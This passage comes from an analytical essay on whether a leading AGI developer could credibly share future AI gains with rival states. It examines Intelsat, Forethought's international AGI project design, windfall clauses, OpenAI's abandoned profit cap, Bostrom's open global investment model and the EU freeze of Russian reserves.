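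The Soviet Union had little to gain by joining Intelsat. Most of its long-distance communications were domestic, so a quota based mainly on international traffic would have been small, and the 17% limit on later members meant it could only have been a junior partner. In 1971 it launched its own organisation, Intersputnik, which stayed small. East Germany and North Korea also stayed out of Intelsat. *Soviet Space Cooperation* reports that the Soviet Union used Intelsat's satellites as a paying customer, sent observers to its meetings and, in 1985, showed interest in joining.

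The United States also used Intelsat against the Soviet Union. When Canada and the European members asked for domestic or regional satellites outside the shared system, a declassified paper in the US National Archives argued for refusing, partly because a change of policy would make it easier for Moscow to attract members to Intersputnik. A second paper in the archives warned that a Soviet satellite shared with countries such as India and Egypt would strengthen the Soviet position "entirely at American expense". Intelsat thus gave other countries a reason not to join Intersputnik, but it offered the Soviet Union very little.

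The Soviet Union could accept this because communications satellites did not threaten its survival and it could build its own. Intelsat therefore shows that a leader can share ownership with allies who need its technology, but it provides almost no evidence that a minority stake would satisfy a state that feared the technology might leave it defenceless.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a similar organisation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong, but hopes to have a design ready in case governments suddenly want such a project.

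The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Members would share the project's profits in proportion to their investment.

| Holder | Share of equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion to its share |
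| The eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion to their shares |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally between countries, half by population |
| Other countries and large companies | 23% | Sold in stages; companies have no votes |

Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The draft treaty would require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations to get the project's permission and accept monitoring. Non-members that respected this limit and did not attack members would be in good standing and would receive their part of the 10%, limited access to the project's AI and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all trade in AI. The project would hire one or more companies to train models perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise have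 built, so that it was far enough ahead to slow down when necessary.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). To stop the United States from seizing the project once it had succeeded, half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. If engineers can make this work, nobody could decrypt the weights unless six founders agreed.

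Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks Washington would not otherwise agree. The United States already dominates AI, and without the project it would most likely develop AGI alone. Forethought does not propose China as a founder because it presumes that Washington would refuse, but it would encourage China to join later. It leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier.

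It also has principled reasons for putting democracies in charge. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might gain so much power that it became a de facto world government. Several democracies could check one another if one of them turned authoritarian, and including every country might weaken that protection. In a survey covering 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

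### Would the promises survive AGI?

The American majority leaves the other founders with a version of the original problem. They now have leverage similar to what ground stations gave other countries in the 1960s, because the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and on the companies that use them. But every call needs a ground station, whereas a chip keeps working even if its supplier later regrets selling it. Forethought acknowledges that this dependence could end if the United States developed its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to build AGI.

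The shutdown switches and divided weights are meant to replace this lost leverage. They would make a sudden seizure harder, but half the computing power would be on American soil, and the weights would presumably have to be decrypted there to be used. Their value depends on whether hardware can enforce an agreement against the government that physically controls it.

The planned renegotiation would also come at a worse time than Intelsat's did. The interim terms would last until 2045 or until five years after the project developed AGI, whichever came first. Forethought wants to postpone permanent decisions until people can use AGI to think them through. But by then the United States might be far stronger than its partners, and it would have little reason to accept a cap on its votes like the one it accepted in 1971.

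China's position would be weaker still. The major decisions include amending the treaty and judging whether a country is in good standing, so the founders could vote to end the payments to everyone else. Together they would hold 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds they need, so they would have to be almost unanimous. One of the larger founders, perhaps Germany or Japan, could protect China by taking its side, but the proposal gives no reason to expect that in a crisis.

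The United States might not even need the other founders' votes. If companies bought the entire 23% and their shares were excluded from the vote count, it would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes. The rule that six founders must agree would still restrain it, but the draft treaty omits that rule.

China's claim would also be small. With about a sixth of the world's population, it would get less than 1% of the equity without paying, even if it kept to the training limit. In the earlier example, the rival needed secure claims on about 18% of everything the two sides would later divide. China could reach that figure only by buying most of the shares on sale, and it would gain only if they became worth more than it had paid. In return, it would give up training the models that might have kept it strong enough to enforce its claims.

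Sharing the project among allies could even make China's fears worse. Forethought expects outside countries to find it somewhat harder to restore the balance of power by threatening a consortium than by threatening a single government, because the consortium would have more military power and could control the whole chip supply chain. China would therefore face a larger shift in power. Forethought recognises that countries left out might steal the weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres, so it wants them to receive large benefits and credible reassurances. But the promise to respect their sovereignty is no better backed than the pledge of non-intervention that the United States gave Iran in 1981. Forethought's 2025 study leaves open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage.

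The treaty could fix part of this. The 1964 agreement barred members from imposing new financial obligations on any member without its consent, and a similar clause could prevent the founders from cancelling a country's equity without its agreement. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power, but a veto limited to a country's own payments would not give China a say in how the project trained or used its AI. But the clause would protect China only while the founders chose to obey it, or while someone outside their control held assets that could compensate China for a breach.

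## Promises to give away windfall profits

Intelsat's members bound themselves by treaty, but a company can act alone and much sooner by signing a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. This commitment, known as windfall sharing, costs little at first because the company may never earn such profits. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019 and dropped it six years later.

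### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report for Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. A company that adopts the clause signs a binding contract to donate part of its profits in any year when they exceed a set fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The money goes to a separate body that must spend it for the benefit of humanity.

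*The Windfall Clause*, a short 2019 paper, defined a windfall as profits that a company could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. The 2020 report of the same name defines it numerically instead, which leaves less to argue about. Its illustrative rates work like income tax bands, so each rate applies only to the profits inside its band.

| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
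|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488 billion, a little under 10% of that profit.

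In 2018 Apple's profits were about 0.06% of gross world product, and only Saudi Aramco's were above 0.1%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached 1%. They included the 1% payment rate so that a company would get used to paying before the sums became large, and would find it harder to claim later that it had never meant to be bound.

The clause is mainly a response to unemployment and inequality, and it would do little to buy a rival's consent. If the distributor paid everyone in the world equally, a country with a sixth of the world's people would get $81 billion in this example, or 1.6% of the company's profits. Even if the company's profits equalled world output, it would donate only 47% of them. That country would then get about 8% of the profits, less than half of the 18% that the rival needed in the earlier example. A company could write a clause that favoured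 particular rivals, but it would then have to justify the choice to its own government.

### Why signing looked cheap

To estimate what the promise costs, O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060. If it succeeds, it pays $488 billion every year from then on. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments would be worth $65 billion in 2019, so a 1% chance of having to make them costs $649 million. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor, Gilead Sciences, gave away in 2015.

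In return, the company might find it easier to recruit researchers, and governments might be less likely to tax it heavily or nationalise it. Companies have made such offers before. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs, made so much money that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused it because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

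The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the windfall is distant and unlikely. With the same method, a windfall four years away instead of 41 raises the expected cost from $649 million to $32 billion. If the company also puts its chance of success at 10%, the cost is $320 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive for this reason, and argue that signing is evidence that a company does not expect a windfall soon. But rivals care most about the companies likely to succeed, which have the strongest reason not to sign.

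Investors may also prefer a competitor that has not signed, since it can offer them higher returns. In response, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that signatories donate non-voting shares instead of cash, and that they be allowed to sell new shares that would be paid out before the donated ones. They say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it would still put signatories at a disadvantage.

### The case under American corporate law

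Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and shareholders can sue if they give its money away. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgment but expect donations to be reasonable in size. They use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative rates, a company's donation would exceed 10% of its profits once profits passed about 1.9% of gross world product.

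O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when one valuation put the company at $100 million. By 2013 Zuckerberg had made more than $5.3 billion from the options. That would have been absurd pay in 2005, but the options were a reasonable gamble when Facebook issued them.

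Shareholders would also have little time to object. Delaware courts generally allow three years from the original decision for claims that directors breached their duties. In 1990, shareholders sued over a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986, arguing that each payment was a new wrong, but the court disagreed. If courts treated a windfall clause the same way, nobody could challenge it decades later, when the payments began.

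No court has ruled on a contract to give away windfall profits. Directors can defend signing one on the grounds of its low expected cost, but only while a windfall is improbable. Directors who expected a windfall within a few years would be signing away hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that is clearly ahead in AI may therefore have lost both its best legal defence for signing and its financial reason to sign.

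### If the company refuses to pay

O'Keefe and colleagues expect American courts to enforce the clause, because American law favours promises to charities. But a recipient also needs a useful remedy if the company breaks the contract. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of a series that a law student shelved in 2023, concludes that English law offers almost none. Other common-law countries, including the United States, calculate damages in broadly similar ways.

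If the company misses a payment, a court can work out the debt from its accounts. The recipient is in a weaker position if the company breaks the contract before the profits arrive, for example by disposing of the AI system that would have earned them. The court must then value the lost chance of a windfall. English courts compensate only for losses that both sides could have regarded as reasonably likely when they signed, and they ignore chances they consider merely speculative. To argue that the loss doesn't qualify, the company could quote its own directors, who had justified signing on the grounds that a windfall was very unlikely.

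If the company privately believes it has a 50% chance of a windfall and the judge puts the chance at 1%, the damages would be a fiftieth of the loss implied by the company's own estimate. The contract could have a panel of experts estimate the chance, but the company would want sceptics on the panel. The contract could also state that both sides consider a windfall realistic, but a court might strike that statement out as a penalty, and the statement would undermine the directors' defence against their shareholders.

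The recipient could instead ask the court to order the company to do what it promised. English judges grant such orders at their discretion, and usually refuse when money would be adequate compensation, as it normally would be for a broken promise to pay money. They also refuse if the recipient gave nothing in return for the promise. They would be more likely to order a company to hand over promised shares of a special class, because the recipient could not buy them elsewhere.

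A company might also try to avoid the contract by transferring the AI system to another company. O'Keefe and colleagues think this would rarely be profitable, because the clause would apply to the sale price as profit, and selling for less than the full value would cheat shareholders. But the argument assumes the price reflects what the system will earn. If only the main shareholders know how good it is, they can sell it cheaply to a second company that has not signed the contract, take payment in that company's shares and keep most of the gain. Courts can look through a sham company set up to evade a contract, but they won't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith.

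The company therefore has a reason to break the promise deliberately, which lawyers call efficient breach. In the $5 trillion example, keeping the promise costs $488 billion a year. If the company thinks it has a 50% chance of losing in court, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $244 billion a year plus legal fees. The company may still pay, either to protect its reputation or because its managers want to, but a rival could not force it to act on those motives.

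English courts have also been reluctant to enforce general duties of good faith, which the recipient would need as protection against unforeseen loopholes. *England & Wales & Windfalls* raises another risk, though it considers it unlikely. If several AI companies publicly encouraged one another to sign, the competition authority might decide that they were coordinating to weaken competition. Their contracts would then be void, releasing every signatory at once.

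O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company owing these sums would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest giving the recipients a share in the company and access to any AI that would help it in court.

### What an irrevocable trust would add

In a trust, a trustee owns assets and must use them for named beneficiaries. If the trust is irrevocable, whoever set it up cannot cancel it or take the assets back. A company could put some of its shares into such a trust before it became powerful, perhaps with a neutral country's bank as trustee.

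The beneficiaries would then be in a stronger legal position than someone waiting for a donation. The trustee would already own the shares, so no court would have to estimate the odds of a windfall. A company that stopped cooperating would have to take the shares back instead of just failing to pay. If a dishonest trustee sold the shares, the beneficiaries could generally recover them from anyone except an innocent buyer.

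A trust protects only the assets it holds. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as an equal beneficiary, but the company would start paying into it only after earning a windfall. Until then, the trust would own only the company's promise, which would be hard to enforce. Iran's Security Account also depended on promised deposits.

Even a trust that owned shares from the start would depend on the law of the company's home country. A trustee in Switzerland can hold shares in a Delaware company, but American law determines what rights those shares carry. Congress could freeze them or forbid dividends to foreign beneficiaries. It could also tax the company so heavily that little was left to distribute, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a private contract cannot override a tax. Chad's parliament abolished the country's fund for future generations with a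 single law.

The company can also reduce the value of the shares by issuing many new ones or shifting its best business elsewhere, unless the terms forbid this and someone can enforce them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up several trusts in different countries and cutting off any that become corrupt. This would protect the beneficiaries against one bad trustee or government. But whoever decides which trusts are corrupt could also cut off an honest one, so a rival would want a say in that decision.

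### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first group. Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit, whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and employees. O'Keefe and colleagues cited the cap as a precedent for their proposal.

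The company abandoned the cap in its restructuring of October 2025, when the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In a letter to employees that May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had argued that the cap made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. He also wrote that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services widely available, and that ordinary shares were simpler.

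The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its rights to the excess profits in exchange for about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It also received a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Starting from the 2025 price, that would make the company worth more than $5 trillion.

Whether this was a good exchange for the public depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the capped investors and employees could have claimed $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. The table leaves out the warrant and later share issues.

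| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the stake is worth more until the company reaches about $1.35 trillion, and the cap is worth more above that. The warrant would return some of the difference at very high valuations. The Foundation gave up most of its claim on an extreme success and received a large, secure claim on an ordinary one. This may well be an improvement for a charity that wants to spend money soon, since it can sell shares long before any windfall. But the cap would have paid most in the extreme cases that a windfall clause is meant for and that an AI leader's rivals fear.

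Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, also welcomes the Foundation's stake, which it valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. But it objects to the loss of the cap, which had limited investors' influence in futures where OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. It calls the restructuring as a whole "a major loss for the public".

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to oppose OpenAI's change, and they obtained 20 concessions before letting it proceed. The Foundation alone appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. The directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but this rule doesn't cover decisions about profits.

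The nonprofit was poorly placed to protect its own claim because, in September 2026, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, was also a director of the company. The company had until late October to name a second person who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and Not For Private Gain reported that it had not yet done so. The Foundation also had no chief executive, and the group found no sign that it employed anyone to oversee the company. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

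A rival government would not share leaders with the company that owed it money, so it could refuse an exchange it thought unfair. But it could not count on any court having as much power over the company as the attorneys general had over OpenAI. OpenAI needed their approval and operated under their states' laws, and they still let it replace the cap.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued to reverse the change, seeking $150 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to its nonprofit form. Cravath (2026), an American law firm, reported that a jury found the claims had come too late. O'Keefe and colleagues expected time limits on lawsuits to protect a windfall clause from shareholders, but in this case they protected the company from someone trying to hold it to its original purpose.

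OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, also included a promise that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, concluded that the clause appeared to have ended on 27 April 2026. In both cases, OpenAI changed the terms before the event that would have triggered them.

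### What became of the proposal

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause by late 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, backed a project to be ready in case one did. The project, called the Windfall Trust after the Oxford sketch, would hold a fund in which everyone on earth had a share. *Windfall Trust*, a recorded talk by Yelizarova, one of the project's founding researchers, describes the search for a legal form that could receive a company's payments and last a long time. The candidates included a trust in Guernsey, a Swiss association, a Singapore company and a waqf, the perpetual endowment of Islamic law.

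The organisation has since moved towards advising governments. *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*, a podcast from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes it as a "policy accelerator" that prepares governments for the economic effects of AI. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* offers to help countries plan for serious economic disruption. In July 2026 the organisation brought 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations to Washington to compare two possible futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. The original idea still has supporters, including Yelizarova, who argues in *The Missing Institution* for a global dividend that would pay people everywhere a share of AI wealth.

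The OpenAI Foundation gave up its claim on the excess profits, but its *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* now lists "windfall or excess-returns mechanisms" among the ideas worth testing. It also mentions public wealth funds, which could hold stakes in AI companies for a country's citizens. The Foundation reasons that if wages come to matter less, people will need lasting stakes in the systems that create wealth.

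The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* argues that societies should spread the opportunity to benefit from AI early, rather than wait for a windfall, so that less inequality arises. The paper is about inequality within societies, but a rival state has an additional reason to prefer early access to AI over a later payment, since that access might leave it strong enough to insist on being paid.

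## Shares in AI companies held by foreign states

A rival that doubts an AI company will give its profits away could buy part of the company. Alphabet and Meta shares trade on the stock market, and foreign state funds have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which are private. A shareholder owns its claim on future profits from the day it acquires the shares, perhaps years before the leader's power grows. But the leader's home state makes the laws that determine what the shares are worth, and it will still make them after the shift in power.

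### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies should build AGI and that investors worldwide, including governments, should be able to buy shares in them. The host state, most likely the United States, would regulate the companies and promise to respect their property. Bostrom presents the model as an improved version of current arrangements. He argues against nationalisation, which would exclude everyone except the 4.2% of the world's people who live in the United States. He intends the model for the years before superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may have to change fundamentally.

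In one version, a single American company pulls far ahead with official help, including subsidies, tax breaks and limits on its competitors' access to chips. Strategic rivals could buy shares too, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. In another version, several companies compete, and a cautious investor buys shares in all of them. In either case, private investors could supply much of the money, and the companies could start under existing corporate law, whereas a project modelled on Intelsat would have to wait for a treaty.

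Bostrom expects shares to change a rival's behaviour only a little. China might keep its own AGI programme even if it owned a large part of the American companies and trusted the United States to respect its property. Owning shares would not entitle it to use the most powerful systems, and the United States might refuse to export them. Shares might still make China's programme smaller or less urgent. He can imagine shares persuading a rival to stop if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

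### How a share transfers future profits now

The price of a share reflects the profits investors expect the company to earn. Suppose an AI company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Ignoring interest, it is worth $1 trillion today. In the earlier example, the rival needed secure claims on about 18% of the later gains. An 18% stake in this company is worth $180 billion now and will be worth $1.8 trillion if the company succeeds. The leader can hand over the stake without first earning or borrowing the $1.8 trillion, so shares ease the liquidity constraint.

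Shares also pay most when AI succeeds, which is when the leader's power grows and the rival most needs the money. If AI disappoints, the shares lose their value, but the leader's power has not grown. The leader would owe nothing in that case, whereas it would still have to repay a loan.

A rival that buys shares at the market price gets insurance but no compensation. If it pays $180 billion for a 10% chance of $1.8 trillion, it breaks even on average. To compensate it, the leader would have to give it the shares or sell them below the market price. A government that expects more from AI than the market does could still see the purchase as a bargain. If it put the chance of success at 30%, it would value the same stake at $540 billion.

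At the valuation OpenAI used in its October 2025 restructuring, 20% of the company would have cost about $100 billion. China has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, so it could afford that. It could buy existing shares from other investors, rather than new ones from OpenAI, so that its money would not help pay for more chips.

### Bostrom's safeguards

Bostrom expects the host government to be strongly tempted to interfere with a successful AGI company and to be able to cite national security as an excuse. American arms manufacturers protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. But an AI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for the jobs it had automated. Bostrom therefore wants the government to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell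 their shares. The table lists his main ways of making that promise believable and the weaknesses each would have against a much stronger leader.

| Safeguard | How it would work | How a stronger leader might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and treaties | Congress or a treaty protects foreign investors, and a holding company abroad owns some of the intellectual property | Repeal the law, leave the treaty or order staff at home to stop cooperating with the holding company |
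| Assets abroad | The company keeps some data centres and copies of its models in other countries | Keep the best researchers and the newest models at home |
| Kill switches | Several foreign governments can jointly shut down data centres in the leader's territory | Remove the switches or build data centres without them |
| Influential shareholders | Rich and powerful people own shares and oppose any seizure | Seize or freeze only one country's shares |

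The switches would shut the data centres down by default unless enough countries sent regular signed messages. If nine countries each held a cryptographic key for signing these messages, and at least four had to send them to keep the machines running, any six could stop the machines by staying silent. No single country could sabotage the project, but a rival with one key would need five others to join it in a shutdown.

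Bostrom considers the influential shareholders an important feature of his model. He compares them to the prominent local families that multinational companies bring in as partners when they build expensive projects in countries with unreliable courts. Nationalising the whole company would hurt these shareholders, so they would resist it. They would have less reason to object if the government took only a hostile state's shares, and might even gain if it shared out the proceeds.

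As a last resort, a foreign government could also seize the company's data centres on its own territory. This is the only one of his suggestions that a rival could carry out alone. It would work only if the US government had let the company build something valuable there.

### What the critics object to

Readers of Bostrom's paper raised three main objections. The first is that the model will not work because it assumes strong property rights. The Chinese government restricts foreign investment and has a great deal of control over Chinese companies, so outsiders could hardly rely on owning part of a Chinese AGI company. Some critics think American promises under President Trump are no more reliable.

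He replied that weak property rights make the model less likely to happen, not less desirable. Foreign investors still buy American government bonds, and in 2025 the interest rate on 30-year bonds was not especially high by historical standards. He takes this as a sign that people trust the country's basic financial promises even if they doubt its other ones. One critic answered that investors like himself hold American assets because a crash there would hurt every other market too. The bond market is also weak evidence about AI, because it reflects confidence in a government that needs to keep borrowing, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need to.

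Other critics argue that the model would leave the present situation largely unchanged, and would not by itself prevent misuse, stop an AI from seizing power or lead to a pause in development. He answered that governments could add most of these protections through ordinary regulation, and that both the company and the host state could block a dangerous system, whereas in a government project only the government could. He conceded that anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether should prefer another plan.

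The last objection is that the model would protect the fortunes of people who increased the risk of catastrophe by starting AI companies. One critic had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion. When he wrote in 2025, the company was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom opposed confiscating money from people who had followed the rules of their time, and preferred moral criticism. He would accept higher taxes on very large incomes, such as an extra 10% above $1 trillion, but thought that rates approaching 100% would be incompatible with the model.

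This concession weakens the promise to foreign shareholders, because the host state would decide which rates between an extra 10% and 100% counted as confiscation.

### What Europe did with Russia's reserves

Russia's central bank still owns its reserves in Europe but cannot use them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union froze about €210 billion of them, according to Dawn's *EU agrees to freeze Russian assets* (2025). Most of this is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. Euroclear puts its share at €204 billion, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026), but The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026) gives about €185 billion. The United States could probably freeze a foreign state's shares in an American AI company in a similar way, because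 a depository in New York holds most listed American shares.

At first, all 27 member states had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so a single government could have ended it. The Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies (SIEPS) explains that on 12 December 2025 they replaced this arrangement with a ban that needed only a qualified majority. To do this, they used the EU's emergency economic powers instead of its foreign policy powers. This avoided the veto that Russia might have counted on from a friendly member.

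*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (Council of the EU, 2025) contains the ban and leaves the ownership of the assets unchanged. Nobody may transfer them to Russia's central bank or pay it compensation, and no court in the EU may enforce a judgment the bank wins elsewhere over the ban. As the bank's bonds mature, the proceeds build up as cash at Euroclear. Under the regulation, this cash does not belong to the bank, which keeps only a claim on Euroclear that it cannot collect.

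Euroclear invests the cash and earned €3.6 billion from it in the first nine months of 2026, a return of roughly 2.4% a year. It passes most of these earnings to the EU, which had received €8 billion for Ukraine by then, according to the Kyiv Independent. An owner that went without this return for ten years and then recovered all its original money would have about a fifth less than if it had earned the return.

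Before the ban can end, Russia must stop the war, pay Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction, and stop acting in ways that threaten serious damage to Europe's economy. The governments that imposed the ban would then still have to amend it. In the hostage deal of 1981, by contrast, a neutral state's certificate was enough to release the money. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is effectively permanent and that the EU exceeded its powers.

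Russia has had little success in court, although a Moscow court awarded its central bank nearly €200 billion in damages from Euroclear in May 2026, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026). In July, the EU tightened its rules against recognising such judgments, and the bank complains that the change also hinders it outside Europe. The bank's lawyers told a Brussels court that "miraculous changes" in the new text dealt with legal problems they had already raised, as The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reports.

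The bank has also asked the EU's General Court to strike down the rules. In October the court let 12 member states and the European Commission join the case over the original ban, according to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency. A month earlier it had rejected Hungary's challenge to spending the profits on Ukraine. RMF24's *Na tę decyzję czekała Moskwa. Klęska Węgier* reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction over such foreign policy choices. American judges might rule similarly if a rival sued over its AI shares, since they also tend to defer to the government on national security.

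### Why Europe has not taken the money

European governments have kept Russia's reserves frozen for almost five years without confiscating them, although they badly need money for Ukraine. In December 2025 they considered using the assets to fund a loan to Ukraine, but Belgium feared it would bear the legal and financial risk. EU leaders agreed to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Ukraine must repay the loan only if it receives reparations, and the leaders reserved the right to use the Russian assets for repayment.

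Ukraine and several member states raised the idea again in 2026. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, said in October that he was certain the Commission would not reopen the debate, and officials told Kyiv Independent that the idea was "at the bottom" of the Commission's options. In November the Commission proposed lending Ukraine another €45 billion. EU leaders failed to agree on the loan at a summit that ended on 27 November and planned to discuss it again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026).

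Europe has held back partly because it needs foreign investors. The Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026) reports a Euroclear director's warning that using the reserves could frighten investors away and make it more expensive to attract capital. Russia can also retaliate, and has already seized European companies' assets on its territory or forced their owners to sell. Similar concerns might protect a rival's AI shares for a while, but they would weaken if the leader became rich enough to do without foreign money and its companies had little left in the rival's territory.

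Russia invaded a neighbour, so its case differs from that of a rival that kept the peace. An AI leader might want its rival to own shares as a deposit for good behaviour, which the rival would lose if it attacked. But the leader's government would decide whether the rival had misbehaved. Under the European ban, sabotage and cyberattacks count against Russia as well as the war. AI rivals are likely to accuse each other of sabotage and cyberattacks, and the evidence will often be secret.

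### Who owns AI companies now

Some governments friendly to the United States already hold shares in American AI companies. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar both depend on the United States for chips and military protection. Their investments help finance the American lead, so they are weak evidence of how Washington would treat investment by a rival.

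Chinese investors face much tighter limits. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases and can block even a minority stake or limit the investor's votes and access to information. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restrict Chinese investment in sensitive technologies, including AI. He still welcomed passive investment from any country, meaning shares without control, board seats or access to technology. Congress had gone further with TikTok in 2024, threatening to ban the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business.

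A country on poor terms with the US government can still own a small indirect stake in the leading AI developers. Bostrom's example is buying shares in SoftBank, a listed Japanese company that has invested in private AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to list their shares, which would let small investors in many countries buy them directly. But CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment in the United States, could stop China's government from building up a large stake.

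He notes two drawbacks of listing for the companies: they would have to publish information useful to competitors, and they might lose some control to outside shareholders. They can limit the loss of control with shares that carry extra votes. Alphabet and Meta have such shares, so their founders can outvote all other shareholders.

Proposals to give the public a stake in AI companies, such as OpenAI's suggested Public Wealth Fund, would mostly benefit people in the leader's own country. An American fund would pay American citizens, and a rival would receive nothing. The fund could also change how voters see foreign shareholders, because voters who own shares would have a reason to oppose a tax on all AI profits but would gain from any measure that moved value from foreign shareholders to the fund.

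The US government has already taken shares in a technology company by diluting other investors. In August 2025 it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants the company was already due to receive. Intel issued new shares below the market price, which reduced its existing shareholders' percentage of the company. Intel received the grant money in return, but its shareholders had not expected to give up part of their ownership for it.

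### Dividends or votes

A rival might be content with dividends as compensation, but it needs votes if it wants influence. Bostrom suggests separating dividends from votes by creating shares with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but only citizens of countries that accepted common rules for AI could buy the others. Suppose that 99% of the shares carry one vote each and 1% carry 1,000. A rival that owns 20% of the company, all in one-vote shares, has less than 2% of the votes, while the holders of the 1,000-vote shares have 91%.

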